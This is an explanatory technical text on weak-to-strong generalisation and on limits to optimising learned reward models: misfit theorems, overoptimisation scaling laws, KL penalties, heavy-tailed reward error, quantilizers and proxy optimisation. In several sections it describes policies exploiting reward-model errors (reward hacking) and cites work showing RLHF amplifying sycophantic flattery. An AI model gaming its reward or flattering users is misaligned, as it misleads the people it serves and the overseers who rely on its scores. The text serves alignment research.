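The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training moves the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training instead raises the student's probability slightly. Because α starts low, the teacher's labels can still change the student's low-confidence predictions early in training.

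This method raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and lowered accuracy on some data sets. The method reinforces the student's confident mistakes as well as its correct answers, which helps explain these weaker results. It also used some outside information, because the researchers had balanced the two classes in their data and set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes".

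General ways of limiting the fit were much less useful. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger penalties on the weights, averaging weights during training, or Kumar and colleagues' method of training the last layer first, though they did not fully tune these methods. Still, the contrast suggests that the students needed to depart from the labels specifically towards what they had already learned in pretraining, and a general penalty doesn't push them that way.

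In *bootstrapping*, each model teaches one slightly larger than itself. On chess, several of these small steps worked better than one large step, especially for the largest students. The method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### Which mistakes a student copies

Without the confidence loss, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, despite their greater capacity.

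An experiment by Burns and colleagues on science questions helps to explain this. They represented each question by numerical features taken from a medium-sized language model, then gave a linear teacher only the first few features and the student all of them. The student could reproduce the teacher exactly, and was hardly more accurate than it. Next they replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the teacher's error rate. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels, because no feature predicted which labels were wrong.

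Another experiment combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that the student could imitate. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher's original labels. It had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic. A future model trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so could easily copy them. Their student models had also probably been pretrained on material close to many of the language tasks, whereas a superhuman skill might not appear in any training text. The photograph experiment partly addresses the second concern, since its student model had never been trained on image labels.

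### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved that the student must improve on the teacher under certain conditions. The theorem applies to predicting numbers, with squared error as the loss.

Let t be the truth, w the teacher's labels and s the student's predictions, and let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions f and g. The teacher's error is d(w, t) and the student's is d(s, t). The *misfit* is d(s, w), the student's error against the labels it was trained on.

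The theorem makes three assumptions about the set of functions that the student can learn:

- The set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if training adjusts only a linear last layer.
- The set contains the truth t (realizability).
- Training returns the member of the set that is closest to the teacher's labels.

The proof starts by expanding the teacher's error around the student's predictions:

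d(w, t) = d(w, s) + d(s, t) + 2 × average of (t − s)(s − w)

It remains to show that the last term is not negative. Consider moving the student a small fraction ε of the way towards the truth. By convexity, the new function is still in the student's set. Its misfit is

d(s, w) + 2ε × average of (t − s)(s − w) + ε² × d(s, t)

This cannot be below d(s, w), because s already has the smallest misfit in the set. The last two terms therefore sum to at least zero. Dividing them by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves only the middle term, so it cannot be negative. Hence

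d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

For example, suppose the truth and the labels are each a pair of numbers, and the error is the sum of the squared differences. The student can learn only pairs whose second number is zero, so it fits any labels most closely by keeping their first number and replacing the second with zero.

| Truth | Teacher's labels | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
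|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, most of the teacher's error is in the second number, which the student can't represent, so the student avoids 4 of the 5 units of error. The teacher in the second row is equally accurate, but most of its error is in the first number, and the student copies that error in full. The gain equals the misfit in both rows. It can exceed the misfit when limits on what the student can represent also rule out some errors in the first number.

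In the third row, the teacher is exactly right and the student does worse. The misfit is 1, as in the second row, but here the student has dropped part of the truth. The theorem does not apply because (2, 1) is outside the student's set.

Each of these students has the lowest misfit its set allows, so it departs from its labels only because that set is limited. If the student could also learn the second number, it would copy the labels exactly, and its error in the first row would rise from 1 to 5. The theorem therefore depends on the student being able to represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes. This fits the science-question experiment, in which the student that could represent every mistake gained almost nothing.

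### How closely the gain follows the misfit

In simulations with small neural networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also tested the theorem on molecules, with a large pretrained network as the student and eight smaller ones as teachers. For one chemical property, they ranked the eight students by the theorem's upper limit on each student's error, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest limit also had the lowest error, but that error was 1.07 and the limit was 0.90, so at least one assumption had failed. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding terms for the distance between the truth and the student's set of functions and for the finite number of labels.

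They then swapped the two models in the simulations, so that the one with better features became the teacher. The misfit now matched the student's *loss* of accuracy, as in the third row of the table. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks much less pretraining data. The deeper network then learned worse features than the shallow one, and training it on the shallow network's labels made the predictions worse. A model's size therefore doesn't determine whether it is the strong one.

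Classification models usually train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this loss and to a wider family called Bregman divergences. The misfit becomes a KL divergence, but the student has to minimise KL(student‖teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(teacher‖student).

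Suppose two kinds of case are equally common and the true probability of "yes" is 0.5 for both. The teacher gives 0.9 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second. The student can learn only a single probability for all cases, and minimising the reversed divergence gives 0.6. The teacher's average divergence from the truth is 0.367 nats and the student's is 0.020, so the gain is 0.347, which equals the misfit. Ordinary training would give 0.55, which is slightly better. The proof requires the reversed divergence, but minimising it does not always give the best student.

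A further difficulty is that the usual classifiers do not form a convex set, because the average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k of them, and the resulting error in the theorem shrinks like 1/√k. With k = 100 and students from the GPT-2 family, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on new cases, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. This seems to be mainly because even a student trained on correct labels could not match them. When the researchers measured errors against that student's predictions instead of the correct labels, the misfit and the gain agreed more closely.

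*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of convexity and realizability. It averages over all the teachers and students that random training might have produced, and adds a correction to the limit on the student's error. For squared error, the correction is twice the product of the typical distance from the student to the truth and the typical distance from the student to the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student.

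This more general result gives a weaker guarantee. If the teacher in the table never varies, the average teacher is the same as the teacher. The limit for the third row is then 0 − 1 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 1, which is exactly the student's error. But the limit for the first row is 5 − 4 + 2 × 1 × 2 = 5, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain, although the student's actual error is 1.

When the student's predictions match those of the average teacher, the correction is zero and the student's gain equals the full misfit. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one ridge regression example as the student grows. They also suggest training the student on the average of several teachers. Both ideas rely on the teachers' errors varying from one training run to another, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that every teacher makes.

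### Students with different features

Burns and colleagues also saw gains on tasks that were easy enough for the teacher to represent well. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain such gains through the noise in the teacher's own training labels. To recognise the make of a car, for example, a strong student might use the logo, which is simple, while its weak teacher uses the shape of the whole car, which is complicated. Noisy training labels lead the teacher to misjudge some shapes. Those mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so the student can average them out like random errors.

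Their analysis is for linear regression on fixed features. Suppose the teacher's features vary in a independent directions and the student's in b, and the two sets overlap in c. The teacher learns from n noisy labels and then labels N new examples for the student. Apart from constant factors, the error from noise is a/n for the teacher and

c/n + (b/N) × (a − c)/n

for the student. The student inherits the teacher's noise in full where their features overlap, and reduces it by a factor of b/N where they differ.

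With a = 50, b = 10, c = 5, n = 500 and N = 1,000, the teacher's error is 0.100 and the student's is about 0.011. If the student had the same 50 directions as the teacher, its error would also be 0.100.

Not every difference between the models is useful. Dong and colleagues assume that both models' features can express the truth almost perfectly, so nearly all the error comes from noise. A student whose features differed from the teacher's because they missed part of the truth would match the third row of the table.

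The formula also implies that collecting more labels from the same teacher helps only up to a point. In the example, raising N from 1,000 to a million lowers the student's error only from 0.0109 to 0.0100, because c/n does not depend on N. Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its error falls to the lowest possible value as the data grow. Training on one fixed teacher's labels is generally inconsistent. In the first row of the table, the student's error stays at 1 with any number of labels, because every new label repeats the same mistake. More labels can even do harm if the student is flexible enough, because it learns the teacher's mistakes more precisely. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

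### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Early stopping is useful here because a student may learn the general pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's mistakes. In ridge-like regression, early stopping instead limits the noise from a small sample.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses learning from a teacher's flawed labels in a simplified image model. Each image consists of three patches, one of pure noise and two containing evidence about the correct label. This evidence may be easy or hard to learn. In a picture of a dog, the face might be easy evidence and the tail hard evidence. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy kind, so it does no better than chance on images with only hard evidence. The student is a two-layer network that could classify every image correctly.

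The student can improve on the teacher by learning from images that show both a dog's face and its tail. The teacher labels these images correctly by the face, and the student can learn from the labels that the tail also indicates a dog. It can then classify images that show only a tail, where the teacher was guessing.

Suppose 10% of the images have only hard evidence, so the teacher is wrong on 5% of all images. Oh and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero error on new images while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of its training labels. In this example, a student that was always right would disagree with 5% of them. To fit those labels as well, the student has to memorise the noise patches of the mislabelled images. In their simulations, training until the student fitted every label raised its error on new images back to nearly the teacher's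 level. Their proof covers the early improvement but not this later rise in error.

With less data, the student fits all the labels, including the wrong ones. Its error on new images can still be close to zero if the data set is not too small, a form of benign overfitting. Below a certain size, the memorised noise dominates and the overfitting does harm. Whether to stop early therefore depends on both the amount of data and the quality of the labels.

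Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in their language models. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. The students were learning the teacher's mistakes as a general pattern that carried over to new cases, rather than overfitting in the ordinary way, which requires repeated examples.

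It is hard to tell when to stop training without correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because a developer in the situation they are simulating would not have those labels. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with held-out teacher labels recovered 10 points less than the cheating method, leaving only about a third of the benefit. The held-out labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so a student scores better on them when it learns to copy those mistakes. On reward modelling, even the cheating method gained only about 5 points.

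When the teacher was much weaker than the student, using correct labels instead of the teacher's to decide when to stop training added about 15 points without the confidence loss, but only about 5 with it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's error in classification and also advises against training too long on the teacher's labels. By the same analysis, the teacher has to generalise well and give accurate probabilities.

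### Two situations that look the same

Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, because it compares the student only with the teacher. If they could be sure that the misfit theorem applied, they would know that the student was better than the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows what happens when they cannot be sure.

For a student that keeps some directions of the labels and drops the rest, as in the table, Li and Cai give an exact formula:

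gain = squared teacher error in the dropped directions − squared truth in the dropped directions

The three rows of the table give 4 − 0 = 4, 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1. The misfit measures the total the student dropped, but not how much of it was error and how much was truth.

The formula also explains why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. If the truth is (2, 0), a teacher with labels (3.5, 0) has an error of 2.25, less than half the error of the one with labels (1, 2). But its student copies the error in full and also has an error of 2.25, while the other student's error is only 1. Choosing or weighting several teachers by their own accuracy can therefore go badly wrong, and Li and Cai prove that there is no general limit on how much worse the result can be, relative to the best possible weighting. (They compare errors above the minimum that any student of that kind must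 have.)

They then construct two situations that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish. The truth and the labels are now triples, and the student keeps only the first two numbers. In both situations, teacher 1 gives the labels (2, 1, 1) and teacher 2 gives (−2, 1, −1). The truth is (0.5, 0, 1) in situation A and (−0.5, 0, −1) in situation B.

| | Error of teacher 1 | Error of its student | Error of teacher 2 | Error of its student |
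|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Situation B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, the labels and the trained students are the same in both situations, and the misfit is always 1. Yet training on teacher 1's labels raises the error by 1 in situation A and lowers it by 3 in situation B. A developer with no correct labels cannot tell the two situations apart, so any rule for deciding whether the student is better than teacher 1 must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

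Mixing the two teachers' labels does not avoid the problem. The best mixture gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 in situation A and 3/8 in situation B. An even split adds 0.25 to the student's error in both situations. No method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss in the worse of the two situations.

If the truth has no component in the dropped direction, the gain equals the misfit, and developers who knew this could safely use the student. They would still not know the best mixture, because that depends on the part of the truth that the student keeps. But they cannot determine from unlabelled data whether the truth has a component in the dropped direction.

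A few correct labels can be enough. In this example, the three numbers are weights on three inputs, each of which is either 1 or −1. When all three inputs are 1, the correct answer is 1.5 in situation A and −1.5 in situation B, so one accurate label for that case distinguishes the two situations. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to choose among teachers depends on how many relevant possibilities remain open, not on the size of the student's representation. More labels are needed when the labels are noisy or the decision is close. These results assume that the student's predictions are linear in its training labels, which excludes full fine-tuning of a language model. The two situations are still a counterexample to the claim that unlabelled data always suffice.

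The correct labels also have to cover the cases that matter. People supervising a more capable system might be able to check only its easier answers. Burns and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

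## Limits on optimising a learned reward

A language model trained to maximise a reward model's score searches for the highest-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. This is the optimiser's curse, with a vast number of options and errors that need not average out. By contrast, a student trained on a teacher's labels encounters the teacher's mistakes wherever they happen to fall.

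### From human choices to a score

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a network to give each answer a number r. Under the usual *Bradley–Terry* model, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

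A language model's *policy* is the probability it gives to each possible answer. The simplest way to optimise against the reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n answers from the original policy and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the new policy from the original one.

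For best-of-n, this divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)), so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this gives about 3.17 nats. As OpenAI notes in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, the formula is exact if no single answer has a positive probability. A language model's answers have positive probabilities, so the formula gives an upper bound. If only two answers are possible and each has a probability of one half, even best-of-64 cannot move the policy by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. When answers are long and varied, each one is so improbable that the formula is nearly exact.

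### True reward against a "gold" model

Finding out when optimisation starts to do harm requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to make these judgements. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

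The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, RL could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

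Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence.

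KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with RL. RL needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the gold score or the small model's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold score.

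The gold model is also a stand-in for human judgement. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far the small models depart from the gold model, so it cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes.

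These are old models, but the same pattern has appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The RL curve fitted the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

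### How far the preference data can support optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

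σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Optimisation sets the first limit. With σ = 1 and K = 3.17, the gain is at most 2.52, and a perfect judge picking the best of 64 answers would gain about 2.34. The data set the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest. Once K is well above ln(2pM), more optimisation cannot raise this limit.

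To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. In the smallest models, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

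The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Plain ln M explained 99.0% in the same test, and the difference was not statistically significant, though tests on the two larger models did favour the square root. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95–96%, and ln M did marginally better for the smallest model. The researchers approximated RL by reweighting answers that the original policy had already produced, rather than training any policies with it.

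Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM) and warn that going further risks overoptimisation, but their theorem shows only that the possible gain levels off. In their proof that the gain is achievable, the reward model's score is the average true reward given the data, so the outputs it scores highest are worth what it predicts, and extra optimisation does no harm. The gold score can fall only if the reward model makes errors that a Bayesian with the right prior would not make. The recommended limit also depends on p, which developers don't know. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 13 nats if p is 1 and about 6 if p is one in a thousand.

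### The optimum under a KL penalty

Instead of deciding when to stop, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. They then maximise

average of r under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the constant in Gao and colleagues' curves. Define a new policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The rearrangement that gave the Gibbs distribution turns the objective into

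β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

which is largest when π = π\*. This optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the original policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. A small β treats the reward model's scores as strong evidence, and a large β treats them as weak evidence. The developer chooses that strength, and nothing guarantees that it matches the reward model's real accuracy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how optimising a learned reward can go wrong. Three answers have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to an irrelevant feature. The third answer does very well on that feature, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The original policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%.

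| Penalty β | Share of third answer | Average score | Average true value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| 0.002 | almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 4.58 |

At first, optimisation mainly replaces the second answer with the first, which is better by both measures. Once the second answer is gone, optimisation can raise the score further only by replacing the first answer with the third.

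The direction of any change follows from the formula for π\*. For any feature g of the answers, its average under π\* minus its average under π₀ equals

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the original policy. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this to flattery. If flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, stronger optimisation produces more flattery, even if the original policy seldom flatters.

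In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Penalised runs did get higher scores from the small reward model at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Later experiments suggest that the damage at a given KL divergence also depends on how the policy was trained. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The penalty pulls a policy back more strongly as it drifts from the original, and the bonus does not. Training stayed stable with the penalty, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus overoptimised severely. Models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained with the bonus reached similar KL divergences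 without collapsing immediately.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a related technique, periodically replacing π₀ with the latest trained policy. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds should end at the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction. But the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements, so the formula for the optimum does not fully describe what training produces.

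### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

Random error alone does not necessarily make the true reward fall. If the error and true quality are independent and normally distributed, the expected true quality of an answer is a fixed fraction of its score, as in shrinkage, so higher-scoring answers are better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must have another cause, and they mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

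Independent errors can also defeat the penalty if extreme values are common enough. Suppose a policy behaves like the original one, except that with probability ε it gives an answer whose error is above some high level t. If the original policy gives such answers with probability a, then

- the average score rises by about ε × t
- the KL divergence is at most ε × ln(1/a)

To raise the average score by 10, the policy needs ε = 10/t. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, with a = 1/t² for example, then setting t to a million gives ε = 0.00001 and a divergence of at most 0.0003 nats. As t rises further, with ε = 10/t, the gain stays at 10 while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The same is true of any larger gain, so no value of β prevents this. The sum Z in the formula for π\* is then infinite, and no optimum exists. With normal errors, a is roughly exp(−t²/2), and the same gain requires a divergence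 of about 5t nats, which quickly becomes too large as t rises.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original policy. They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty for departing from the original policy makes the optimal policies more and more useful. The tails they measured in real reward models were consistent with light-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

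Light tails alone do not ensure safety, because the independence assumption also matters. In the three-answer example, all the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so the error has almost no tail. The true value still fell by more than half from its peak, because the answer with the largest error was also the worst.

In the heavy-tailed example, optimisation mostly achieves nothing, because the language model gives almost the same answers as before. It does harm only if an answer given one time in 100,000 can be extremely bad.

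### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A KL penalty is weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose the original policy gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times. A new policy can give one once in a hundred times, a ten-million-fold increase, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.15 nats.

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a limit on optimisation that bounds the increase in expected cost. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by the estimated objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1%, actions in the top group become 100 times as likely and all others are ruled out, so the expected value of any cost that is never negative rises at most 100-fold. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under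 the trusted distribution would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance under the quantilizer.

This guarantee holds for every such cost, including those the designers never thought of. It does not depend on the tails of the error or on whether the error is independent of true quality. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The chosen answer is one of n ordinary draws, so its expected cost is at most n times that of a single draw. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer therefore have the same 100-fold limit, though their KL divergences are about 3.6 and 4.6 nats respectively.

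A 100-fold increase in risk is reassuring only if the original risk is tiny. If the trusted distribution causes serious harm one time in a thousand, the guarantee allows it one time in ten. A quantilizer can also make ordinary results worse. In the three-answer example, the top 1% contains only the third answer, whose true value is 0.4. Sampling from the top 51% would give 0.89, slightly better than any row in the table, but finding that fraction requires knowing the true values.

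The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system samples separately from the top 1% of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 100^10 times as likely. To keep the overall limit at 100 times, the designers have to rank whole sequences and sample from the top 1%.

### How much information a safe reward would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent maximises a fixed reward without restraint. They compare the outcome with two baselines. A robot that sends random commands to its joints falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two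 baselines.

In the simplest version of their model, a share s of all outcomes is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. Each outcome is achievable with probability a, and the designers don't know in advance which ones are. To reach an average value of V, the reward must contain at least

(1/a) × KL(V‖s)

bits of information about what the designers want, where KL(V‖s) is the divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities V and s. The second factor reflects the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The first reflects the need for alternatives, because any particular safe outcome will probably turn out to be unachievable.

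With V = 0.5, s = 0.01 and a = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, roughly eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues' largest data set contains. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement, in which specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the designers would need millions or billions of outcomes.

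Those figures depend on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real reward models generalise, which is why people train them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the first factor could be just as large when outcomes fall into groups of equal value. But the second factor may be much smaller. If one group in a hundred is safe, the minimum could be the modest figure above.

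Their other main result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent restrained by a KL penalty. However few bits of information the designers can provide, some combination of reward and penalty strength will give a better result than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof requires only that, among the policies tied for best without information, some would in fact turn out better than others.

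The covariance formula shows why this is plausible. For very weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change in true value is roughly the covariance between the reward and the true value, divided by β. Any reward with a slight positive correlation with the true value therefore helps at first, just as a little shrinkage always beats none. If such a reward contains less information than the minimum for safety, maximising it without restraint is catastrophic, so moderate optimisation beats both no optimisation and unrestrained maximisation.

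The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be or how large the gain is. It also shows only that a suitable reward exists, which may not be the one the developers have. Both results assume that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent which kept learning people's preferences could do better, but leave that to future work.

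### Whether optimising a proxy must do harm

In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a more sweeping conclusion using a model in which the true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy measures only some of them, and resources are limited. An agent that fully maximises the proxy takes resources away from every unmeasured feature until each is as low as it can go. They claimed that this eventually makes the true value fall if a technical condition called *compactness* holds.

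Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the condition doesn't establish this. He considers two non-negative features, x and y, with a true value of x + y and a limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy measures only x, so maximising it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of about 4.25.

- Starting from (3, 3), the true value falls from 6 to 4.25.
- Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25.

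Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot be what makes optimisation harmful. The theorem guarantees harm only if the unmeasured feature can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below zero. Compactness also excludes any true value with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable state always keeps some unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state but may still improve on the starting point, as it does from (2, 2). Under *Actual Balance*, some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), and it implies that fully optimising the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

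Neth still thinks Actual Balance is often plausible, so he remains wary of maximising proxies. But his results cover only the end point of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins, and a penalty or early stopping prevents the system from reaching that end point. He suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, but concedes that this can be hard to notice, especially if the effects are delayed.

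### Answers that a program can check

All these limits are meant to reduce the harm from errors in the reward, so they should matter less when the reward is more accurate. Developers now train many language models on problems whose answers a program can check, for instance against a known number. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). A model that starts at 10% accuracy reaches only 23% with β = 1, but more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. If the checker is always right, a strong penalty therefore lowers accuracy without correcting any error in the reward.

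The penalty still affects what else changes. Under π\*, the right answers keep their original proportions, and the policy moves by at most ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, on a problem with 10% starting accuracy. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same unreadable solution each time. The objective then no longer determines which of these policies training produces, as with networks that fit their training data exactly.

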